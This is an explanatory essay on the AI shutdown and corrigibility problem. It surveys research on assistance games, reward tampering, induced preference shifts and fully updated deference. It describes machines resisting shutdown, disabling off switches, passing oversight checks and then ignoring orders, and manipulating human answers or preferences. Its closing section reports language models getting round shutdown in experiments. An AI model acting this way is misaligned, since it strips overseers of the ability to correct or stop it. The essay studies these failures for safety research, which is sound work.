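In the last row, the child picks a career by picking a parent. In the middle row, choosing a parent doesn't change the average, since each parent is as likely to say "banker" as "doctor". But if the parents would disagree, the child's objective still depends on which one it asks, so there is no fact about the right career for it to discover.

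Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty, meaning that it never takes a course that is worse than some other course by every reward function it is considering. Any riggable process will lead to such a sacrifice under some relabelling of its rewards. The answer-based Robbie already makes one by persuading Harriet and then serving coffee, since serving coffee without a word is better by 1 point whichever drink she prefers.

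An agent can still have a reason to manipulate its reward when the process that sets it is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent will play at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if its own side loses. With or without the swap, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a White win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap. Armstrong's stricter rule from 2015 forbids this, because the swap changes which side's win is rewarded if the coin lands heads.

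A partial converse also holds. For any unriggable process, an uninfluenceable one produces the same behaviour, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. This offers limited reassurance because it applies to the chess player too, so an agent can lose on purpose while its learning process is formally inference about fixed facts. The reward functions used to construct the uninfluenceable process may also be odd mixtures that no designer had in mind.

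Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid with money, a stethoscope and two parents, where each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. A standard agent adopted the answer of whichever parent it asked first. A counterfactual agent followed the answer the mother would give if the agent went straight to her.

| Situation | Standard agent | Score | Counterfactual agent's score |
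|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother first, though it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Answers are independent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row the standard agent rates its own plan at 4.9, because until it asks, it counts both careers as half right.

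The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose the designers tell a machine to maximize the reward that somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now. The machine can
 write its own reward and put it in the envelope. If the designers instead specify the reward that somebody would have written had the machine stayed off, forging a message gains it nothing. But this method requires the designers to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any learning process that people can modify while it is running to be riggable, and so not uninfluenceable. A machine that takes corrections can still be uninfluenceable if it treats them as evidence and they don't change how it learns.

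### Wanting to know and wanting to control

Both versions of Robbie can use Harriet's answer, but only one gains by dictating it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, show how to tell these cases apart without numbers. They draw a causal influence diagram, which has a node for the machine's decision, its utility and each other variable. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into the decision comes from something the machine observes before choosing.

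A machine may gain by knowing a variable if that variable provides information about its utility that its other observations don't. It may gain by controlling a variable if a chain of arrows in the causal diagram runs from its decision, through the variable, to its utility. The second case is called an instrumental control incentive.

A system that recommends posts to maximize clicks can benefit from knowing the user's opinions before she sees the posts, but it can't change those opinions. The posts can affect her later opinions, which in turn affect what she clicks, so the system may gain by changing them. One remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from her original opinions. It then has nothing to gain from changing her opinions, although it may still change them by accident.

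The diagrams for the two Robbies differ in where one arrow into Robbie's utility starts. It starts at Harriet's answer under the answer-based objective and at her preference under the preference-based one. In the second diagram, her answer affects Robbie's utility only through Robbie's later choice of drink. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) show in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a machine with a preference-based objective can have only one reason to influence what people tell it, which is to make what they say more informative. They count assistance games among these designs.

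They compare it with other designs in a grid where the machine should collect diamonds but is mistakenly programmed to receive reward for rocks. If the machine walks past the user, the user corrects the reward. The machine can also reach the settings and change them itself.

| What the machine maximizes | What it does |
|---|---|
| The reward it will receive | Changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both |
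| Its current reward, foreseeing that later changes would redirect it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Its current reward, planning as if that reward will never change | Neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and ends up collecting diamonds |
| The reward the user intends, learned from what the user provides | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |

The machine in the last row looks for the user because it expects to learn something, which is an example of the value of information. But seeking better evidence can also do harm. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues warn that such a machine might forcibly interrogate people about their preferences. The robot that covered the sign about cold tea was a milder example of this problem.

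The guarantee also assumes that what people tell the machine affects the world only through the machine's own choices. An off switch breaks this assumption because Robbie's decision to disable it affects the outcome through Harriet's press, without passing through any later choice of Robbie's. So even a robot that pursues her existing preference may want to know her opinion without wanting her to be able to switch it off. A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't show that one exists or how strong it is, so whether Robbie disables the switch still depends on the numbers in the off-switch game.

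Finally, the machine needs a model of how answers relate to preferences. Its designers have to supply this model, because the machine never observes preferences directly and so can't learn the relation from experience. A model that assumes people are noisily rational won't describe answers that the machine has distorted. Suppose Robbie always remarks on the smell of the coffee before asking Harriet what she wants, and the remark makes her say "coffee" every time. If Robbie's model leaves out this effect, Robbie will be certain that she wants coffee, but it will be wrong half the time. Robbie has no way to notice that it has misled itself, even though it had no motive to do so.

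### Preferences that change

Everything above assumes that Harriet's preference is fixed. Suppose instead that persuasion changes the preference itself, so that she really comes to want coffee. Coffee is worth 0 to a tea drinker by her old preference and 10 by her new one. A robot that serves her later preference earns 9 by persuading her, and this time her answer is sincere. The proof above fails because P(θ | a) no longer equals P(θ).

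Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, treats this as a serious open problem. He worries that a machine might gradually mould people's preferences, as culture and propaganda already do, to make them easier to satisfy. Newborn infants lack the preferences of adults, and he suspects that people partly absorb theirs from the behaviour they see around them. A machine that looks after a child can't just find out what the child wants from life, because there may be no answer yet. Russell also asks whether a machine should serve the preferences a person has in 2022, those they will have in 2035 or some average of the two.

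Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that recommender systems trained to maximize results over a long period have a direct incentive to shift users' preferences. Their argument doesn't depend on whether the systems in use have actually done so. A blog post on that question, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), calls Russell's claim about social media bold and surprising and asks what supports it.

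*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, lets the reward function change over time. In its example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, converting him yields a net gain by the third step.

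Using only Bob's initial ratings would prevent this, but it would also lock in whatever he believed at the start. If he began as a conspiracy theorist and then lost interest, the system would draw him back. Relying on initial preferences can also make people miserable. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A machine that serves his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him in that life.

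Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find problems with all of them:

| Whose evaluation counts | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making them easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores any objection they had before they changed |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| The person as they would have developed without the machine | Gives up on helping them develop further, and can still reward bad influence |
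| The person at each moment, with any influence on them forbidden | Often permits little beyond doing nothing |
| The person at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Limits what the machine can do, and still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
| One version that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every possible version, none of which may prefer inaction | Often permits only inaction |

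They compare the usual training of language models on human ratings to the second row, because people rate a response after reading it. Training can then reward flattery or hiding information. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

### What decision analysts had studied

Classical decision analysis excluded the hardest of these problems by assumption. In Savage's set-up, actions don't affect which state of the world holds, and the utility function stays the same. A decision-maker therefore can't change the preference it is learning about, or acquire a new objective by asking a question. Everitt, Carey and colleagues point out that the formal definition of the value of information is similarly limited to variables the decision doesn't affect, because nobody can observe the result of a decision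 before making it.

Decision analysts had, however, studied control over ordinary variables. Ross Shachter in 1986 and James Matheson in 1990 wrote about the value of control, what a decision-maker would gain by setting a variable instead of taking it as given. For the firm with the new product, a clairvoyant who predicts success or failure is worth 30, while a wizard who could guarantee success would be worth 100 − 20 = 80. The value of control also covers variables the decision-maker can't influence, so it doesn't predict behaviour. *Agent Incentives* adds the instrumental control incentive to fill that gap.

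Kreps, and Cyert and DeGroot, had also studied uncertain tastes, but their diners' tastes come from chance or experience, and no one else gains by changing them. Economists had long studied employees who influence what their employers find out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the off-switch game to these models, with the difference that an employee has interests of their own, whereas the robot's interests differ from the human's only because nobody can specify the right reward for every situation in advance. In 2015, Armstrong knew of no earlier formal treatment of an agent that manipulates how it acquires its own values.

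## Does deference end once the machine is certain?

If information is the machine's only reason to defer, deference ends once it is certain what an action is worth to people. It then has nothing to learn from their decision, so it gains nothing by letting them decide. This is harmless if the machine is right, but if it is wrong, it stops deferring just when people need to switch it off.

### How fast the incentive shrinks

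For the robot with a normally distributed belief and a best guess of 10, the incentive to defer fell from about 3.96 to 0.04 as the standard deviation fell from 20 to 5. Robbie can get from 20 to 5 quickly. Suppose each observation of Harriet gives it an independent estimate of the action's value that is typically off by 20 points, and its best guess happens to stay at 10:

| Observations | Standard deviation | Incentive to defer | Error rate at which Robbie stops deferring |
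|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 3.96 | 22% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.83 | 7% |
| 15 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.4% |
| 63 | 2.5 | 0.00002 | 1 in 560,000 |

With no observations, Robbie defers to Harriet even if she gets one answer in five wrong, but after 63 observations it defers only if she is practically infallible.

The decline follows from the classical theorem. For the firm with the new product, a clairvoyant was worth 30 and the 80% market test was worth 14. After the test, the clairvoyant is worth 12 if the result was favourable and 20 if it wasn't, which averages 16. The 14 and the 16 add up to the original 30, and the same holds for any test. By the theorem, a free test is never worth less than zero, so the clairvoyant can't be worth more, on average, after the test than before. Likewise, whatever Robbie gains by learning about Harriet elsewhere is subtracted from what it expects to gain from an infallible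 Harriet's decision.

This is true only on average, and a surprise can bring the incentive back. If the firm is 90% sure of success, the clairvoyant is worth 0.1 × 60 = 6. If the 80% test then gives an unfavourable result, the firm's confidence falls to 69% and the clairvoyant's value rises to about 18.

*The Veto Variable* counts a machine's objective as settled only if the machine also trusts its own competence. A machine that knows exactly what people want, but suspects it might make mistakes in providing it, still benefits from having someone who would notice them.

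Designers can also remove the incentive to defer without giving the machine any more information. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, simulated robots that each saw 30 noisy human choices before deciding whether to defer. Over 1,000 runs, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred, while robots that kept even a rough approximation of their uncertainty sometimes did.

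### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks this undermines Russell's proposal. The online encyclopedia Arbital's entry *Problem of fully updated deference* starts with the case for deference. In its example, a machine thinks one of three utility functions is right and gives each a probability of one third. No outcome is close to the best under all three. The machine also believes that people know which function is right, and that if they were left to themselves, things would turn out fairly well by that function.

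The machine begins to pursue the first function and sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It concludes that the first function is wrong, which leaves two at 50% each. In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander turns the three functions into blue paperclips, red paperclips and yellow staples. Suppose the machine can achieve 100 by making only the right product and 0 by making only the wrong one, while people on their own would achieve 60. Its options after ruling out blue paperclips are then:

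| What the machine does next | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Makes only red paperclips, or only yellow staples | 50 |
| Makes half of each | 50 |
| Shuts down and leaves the matter to people | 60 |

The machine prefers to shut down, even though it considers people much less capable than itself. More doubt strengthens this preference. If a thousand products were still possible, guessing would be worth 0.1 and shutting down would still be worth 60.

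Yudkowsky objects that the machine could instead avoid the shutdown, find out which product people want and then make it. If the machine expects to learn the right answer 95% of the time, this option is worth 95, and it is better than shutting down at any success rate above 60%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted that a robot with a second source of information might disable its off switch and consult that source. Yudkowsky's version adds that the machine needn't have learned anything yet. It only has to expect to learn more if it stays on, since it can't learn while it is off. Shutdown is irreversible from the machine's point of view, so it has a reason to stay on, just as the planner had a reason to wait before flooding the valley.

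Arbital argues that if designers blocked this option by making the machine believe it will never learn which function is right, they would lose the deference too. The machine was willing to shut down because it thought people would act differently depending on which function was right. If they would, it can learn from watching them. If people would do the same thing in either case, and the result is good by both functions, the machine can probably find something even better by both. If nothing it could ever observe bears on the question, it averages the functions and acts on the average as though it were certain.

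A machine that keeps learning will reach the same point. Once it has all the evidence it can reasonably get, it averages over any remaining doubt and behaves like a machine with a fixed objective. Nobody needs the off switch if that objective is close to what people want, but if it is far off, the machine has the same reasons to protect itself as the coffee robot. It also has a reason to stop its programmers from editing its prior, since a different prior would lead it to a different objective.

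### Certain and right, or certain and wrong

Russell gives two answers in *Human Compatible*, depending on whether the machine's prior includes the true objective. If it does, and the machine, Robbie, learns until it is certain, it will be certain of the true objective. Robbie then has no incentive to let Harriet switch it off, because she would have no reason to.

*The Veto Variable* gives a reason not to be fully satisfied with this. A machine with a correct and settled goal of human welfare would not harm people, but it would still treat their veto as a risk to that goal. It could reduce the risk by managing the few people who hold the veto. This would barely count against a goal that adds up everyone's welfare, since ten overseers are about one in every 800 million people. People would be well looked after but no longer in charge. Anyone who values control for its own sake would lose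 something, unless the goal also includes that preference.

The outcome is much worse if the prior gives the true value zero probability. In Russell's example, a paperclip is worth 12 cents to Harriet, but Robbie's prior covers only values of 25 cents or more. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by a number that depends on the evidence, so the probability of 12 cents stays at zero however long Robbie watches Harriet.

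In the paperclip game this mistake would do no harm, because Harriet prefers staples whether a paperclip is worth 12 cents or 25. But suppose the wire for each paperclip costs her 20 cents. Every paperclip then leaves her 8 cents worse off, while Robbie is sure that it leaves her at least 5 cents better off. Suppose also that she comments on each one and is noisily rational, with β at 10 cents. She will object to about 69 paperclips in 100, but under Robbie's model she should object to at most 38. Of the values Robbie considers possible, 25 cents best fits her objections, so he becomes more and more certain of it and attributes the objections to error.

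Robbie could notice that something is wrong by comparing how often she objects with how often its model predicts she will. Milli and colleagues built a check like this into their robot. Bayes' rule alone doesn't include one, because it only compares the listed hypotheses with each other.

*Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a 2019 review by a researcher who had spent two summers at Russell's centre in Berkeley, argues that this only partly answers Yudkowsky. Russell wants the machine's prior to include the truth and the machine to be able to add features it had not considered. Even if both work, the reviewer says, the machine may eventually predict everything the human would do and then stop accepting correction. The reviewer allows that this may be fine for someone who is confident that true preferences can be inferred from behaviour.

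Russell and Yudkowsky debated the point in replies that Astral Codex Ten published. Russell thought the coloured paperclips example misrepresented his proposal. He argued that a machine could become certain of something so bad only if its designers had given it a prior that assigned zero probability to everything except people wanting a universe full of paperclips. With a sensible prior, it would stay uncertain for a long time, during which it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

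Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops looking for evidence when it no longer expects more to be worth the effort, which happens well before it is certain. This is standard value-of-information reasoning, and the program that advised pregnant women stopped asking questions by a similar rule. Yudkowsky worries that, with any prior people know how to write down, the average utility function at that point would be so far from human values that pursuing it would be disastrous.

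They also disagreed about priors that are only slightly wrong. Suppose the prior leaves out the true function but includes another that is 0.1% different, so that people get at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had. Russell said this would probably still be far better than what people could achieve alone. Alexander had written that the objection applies even to a function that is only 0.1% different. They were measuring different things, because Russell's 0.1% is lost utility, which makes the result good by definition. A function can also be 99.9% correct in the sense that it includes all but one of a thousand features. If the missing feature is whether a hotel has fire exits, a machine that searches hard for the cheapest good hotel may well find one without any.

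### A switch valued by a faulty model

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what a single programming error can do. A machine can take a safe action or a risky one. The value of the risky action depends on the human's preference, θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The human knows θ and tells the machine what to do. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus sign in the reward function where there should be a minus:

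| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty machine scores it | 2 | 54 |

The faulty machine is uncertain about θ and updates correctly on what the human tells it. But the risky action scores higher for both values of θ, so the machine takes it whatever she says. With θ equally likely to be 0 or 1, this loses 50 in 5% of cases, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. The other 95% of cases contribute at most 1.45, so the human would do better not to use the machine.

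Adding a shutdown command with a value of 0 doesn't help if the machine decides whether to follow it. The machine scores the risky action at 2 or 54, both above 0, so it won't shut down. If the designers instead hard-code the machine to shut down on command, the human has a policy that works. She orders the safe action, then orders a shutdown if the machine disobeys. A correct machine takes the safe action, worth 1, and a faulty one ends up off, worth 0, so the policy is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

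The faulty machine reasons correctly about information, but from the wrong scores. Given those scores, it correctly calculates that the shutdown order of a human who never errs is worth exactly 0. By the true values, being able to stop this machine is worth 2.5, averaged over all the machines that the programmers might have built. The firm could make the same mistake if somebody entered a failed launch in the accounts as +60 instead of −60. Launching would then always look good, and the firm would value the market test at 0 when it was worth 14.

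People want an off switch in case the machine's model is wrong, but a machine that defers to gain information uses that same model to decide what the switch is worth. The value-of-information theorem doesn't protect against a wrong model, because it also relies on the decision-maker's own prior and utilities. Neth worried about strange priors in cases where people might err, but Carey's faulty machine ignores the human even if she never errs.

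Carey also found a gap in the check that Milli and colleagues proposed, which tests the machine's model against the human's orders during a trial period. If the human keeps ordering a good action that the machine can't tell apart from a bad one, the machine records both as the same action, so its predictions look perfect. After the trial period, it acts for itself and always performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the machine will pass the test and then ignore every order to shut down.

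Carey concludes that a shutdown command should work even if the prior, the reward function and the list of actions all contain errors. Some part of the machine has to be correct, but it could be a small module that engineers can verify separately. Hard-coding obedience to the command is not enough, because a machine that foresees the command may avoid receiving it. In another version of the game, for example, the faulty machine takes a route where the shutdown command isn't available.

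### Can a machine keep doubting itself?

Some defenders of assistance games think fully updated deference is a weak objection because it assumes a bad prior. In Yudkowsky's example, the prior assigns the true human utility function a probability of zero. If the prior included that function and the machine's beliefs were accurate, the machine would refuse to shut down only when shutting down really would be worse for people. On this view, the underlying problems are that a broad enough prior is hard to write and that developers may prefer machines that act effectively to machines with accurate beliefs. A programming error like the one in Carey's example could ruin almost any design.

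This defence is right about the source of the problem, but it concedes Yudkowsky's main point. Many researchers were interested in corrigibility because they expected to get the prior wrong and hoped that a machine that accepts correction would let them fix the mistake. Uncertainty about the objective doesn't ensure that they can, because with unlimited evidence the machine's behaviour depends entirely on whether its way of learning preferences leads to the right answer.

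However, unlimited evidence may be a long way off, and a machine that defers for ten years is useful during that time. Designers could use those years to improve the machine's prior, provided that it doesn't anticipate the change and resist it.

In the debate, Russell compared his approach to writing a program that finds square roots instead of guessing the root of one huge number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is probably much simpler than a full list of them, and that looking for such a rule is progress. But a perfect rule would produce what Alexander calls a sovereign, a machine so good that nobody wants to stop it. If the rule were missing a line, the machine wouldn't let anyone add it.

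Russell also argued that staying on and observing is an action like any other, so the off-switch theorem applies to it. He concluded that unless the machine is already certain what people would decide, it should announce its plan and let them stop it. This is correct, and it shows what the two sides disagree about. In the paperclip example, the machine expects 95 from staying on and 60 from shutting down, whichever product people want. Staying on is not the worse choice under any hypothesis it considers, so it is already certain that it should stay on.

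Suppose the machine did have such a hypothesis, and gave a small probability to being so badly flawed that staying on would result in −1,000, however much it learned. Suppose also that people press the switch 99% of the time if the machine is flawed and 1% of the time, by mistake, if it isn't. When they press it, the machine should shut down if its probability of being flawed was more than about 1 in 3,000 before the press. Such a small probability is enough because the possible loss is so large.

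But the machine keeps deferring only if its doubt lasts. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability of being flawed, and that a flawed machine has a 50% chance of getting through a year without an obvious failure, while a sound one always does. Each year without such a failure then roughly halves the probability that the machine is flawed. After five years that probability is below 1 in 3,000, and the machine ignores the switch.

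The central requirement in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) is that a machine must continue to understand that it may be flawed, even as it learns more and corrects its own mistakes. It is easy to write a toy prior in which some abstract belief never changes, but it would be an impressive achievement to build a realistic general reasoner that becomes confident about nearly everything else while remaining unsure of its own judgement. Testing may not show whether designers have succeeded, because the machine's doubt may fade only after long use.

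According to Arbital, it is unclear how a machine could reason in this way. When it sees its programmers approaching the button, it should update its judgement and then trust the result. To defer, it would have to believe that its judgement is still wrong after taking the programmers' alarm into account. Arbital compares this to the Death in Damascus problem from decision theory, in which Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that whichever city you choose will be the wrong one. Nobody has turned the comparison into a working design.

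Some argue that it is unreasonable to ask for deference that never ends. They point out that a Bayesian machine remains open to correction, because enough contrary evidence can always reverse a confident belief. A good reasoner that observes something it considered a one-in-a-billion event should suspect that its list of hypotheses is incomplete and look for new ones. On this view, people with good reasons for their corrections will always have influence. Only unreasonable demands will make the machine stop listening, and no rational agent could be expected to obey those forever. Critics answer that corrigibility was supposed to survive the designers' mistakes, so a disposition that disappears after enough updates doesn't count as corrigibility.

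The critics have the stronger argument about off switches. If people press the switch by mistake 1% of the time, a single press favours the hypothesis that the machine is flawed by 99 to 1. A one-in-a-billion surprise would take about five independent presses. A second press by the same frightened operator isn't independent, and the first was supposed to be enough. It is also sensible for a machine to look for hypotheses outside its original set, but applying Bayes' rule doesn't include that search, so the value-of-information theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will do it.

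### Reasons to defer other than uncertainty

If the machine becomes certain of its objective, designers could give it another reason to accept shutdown. The oldest proposal is indifference, which Soares and colleagues examined. It gives the machine extra utility on shutdown to make up for whatever it expected from continuing. This doesn't require the machine to have any doubt about its objective.

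Like Armstrong's compensated agent, however, the machine has no reason to keep the switch working. Carey tested a simple version in which the machine receives the compensating reward once it reaches the point where people can switch it off. If avoiding that point takes even a little effort, the machine doesn't avoid it and the switch works. But if the machine can gain even a trivial benefit by avoiding it, such as using the switch's parts for something else, it does so and people lose control. A large fixed reward for shutdown is no better, because correct machines then switch themselves off too.

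A newer proposal, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), addresses this weakness by having the machine score its actions by the reward it predicts if it could refuse any update without penalty. The machine then has no reason to give anything up to avoid an update, and a small bonus for accepting updates makes accepting score higher than refusing. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, a longer account of the idea, reports that it worked in small grid worlds and describes this evidence as preliminary.

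Another approach is to rank the machine's objectives and put deference first. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five, from first to last: deferring to people, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure to defer.

For example, the weights could be 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 if the value of the task lies between −1 and 1. Waiting for the human scores +1 on the first objective and acting without her scores −1, a difference of 14 after weighting. The most that acting could gain on truthfulness, caution and the task together is 8 + 3 + 2 = 13. The machine therefore always waits, whatever it believes about the human's preferences or her reliability. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the machine waits only if it expects waiting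 to produce better results.

Nayebi proves that a machine can defer in this way and still do harm on average. Guaranteeing a good result also requires vigilance and caution, as Carey and Everitt defined them. The design tolerates only small errors in what the machine has learned. The machine would still wait if its task objective had a sign error, but a sign error in its deference objective would make it avoid people. The design's advantage is that engineers have much less to check than they would with a prior on human preferences.

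Benavoli and colleagues also put shutdown first. They show that any finite bonus for obeying fails if the machine has enough tasks left. If obeying an order to shut down is worth 100 and each task is worth 10, a machine with eleven tasks left does better by ignoring the order. They instead use a lexicographic utility, so the machine compares two options on obedience first and considers the tasks only if the options tie.

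The incomplete preferences in their title belong to the human. If she has to choose between two options she can't compare, she may choose differently each time. This makes her look unreliable, and a machine without uncertainty will then always avoid her supervision. Letting her say that she can't compare the options removes this problem. In their model, ordinary deference still requires uncertainty, and only the shutdown order has a separate basis. They leave open how to build the ranking into a real system.

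The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes giving the machine incomplete preferences. It would prefer some outcomes to others when it runs for the same length of time in both, but would have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one. It would then have no reason to give anything up for a longer run. *The Veto Variable* acknowledges that its argument doesn't apply to such a machine, because the argument assumes that a single number can represent how much the machine values each outcome.

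*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes how researchers trained agents of this kind in 2026 and what performance the agents lost. In a small grid world, an agent collects coins and can press a button to extend the game from two steps to five. An ordinary agent learns to press it and collects more coins. Thornley's agent chooses at random between the short and long games, and would do so even if the long game offered a thousand times as many coins, so its loss in performance has no upper limit.

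*Revisiting the shutdown problem* doubts that designers should accept this tradeoff, because the arguments that machines will resist shutdown in a catastrophe depend on further assumptions that nobody has defended properly. It grants Thornley's theorem that a machine will prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when it stays on. But an urgent request to shut down is evidence that staying on may be disastrous, so a machine that cares about people should change its preference when it hears the request.

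The experimental evidence is mixed. Researchers gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable models, all from 2025, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Instructing them to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% and 2% for two of them, but only to 72% for the third, Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%. In a separate test of three models, resistance disappeared once researchers explained how to comply.

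These results suggest that some of the resistance came from unclear instructions, and none of the tasks involved serious harm. But the argument that a request is evidence relies again on the value of information, and it works for a machine that treats the request as a sign that it may be wrong. Carey's faulty machine updated correctly on the order and carried on, because none of its hypotheses made stopping the better choice.
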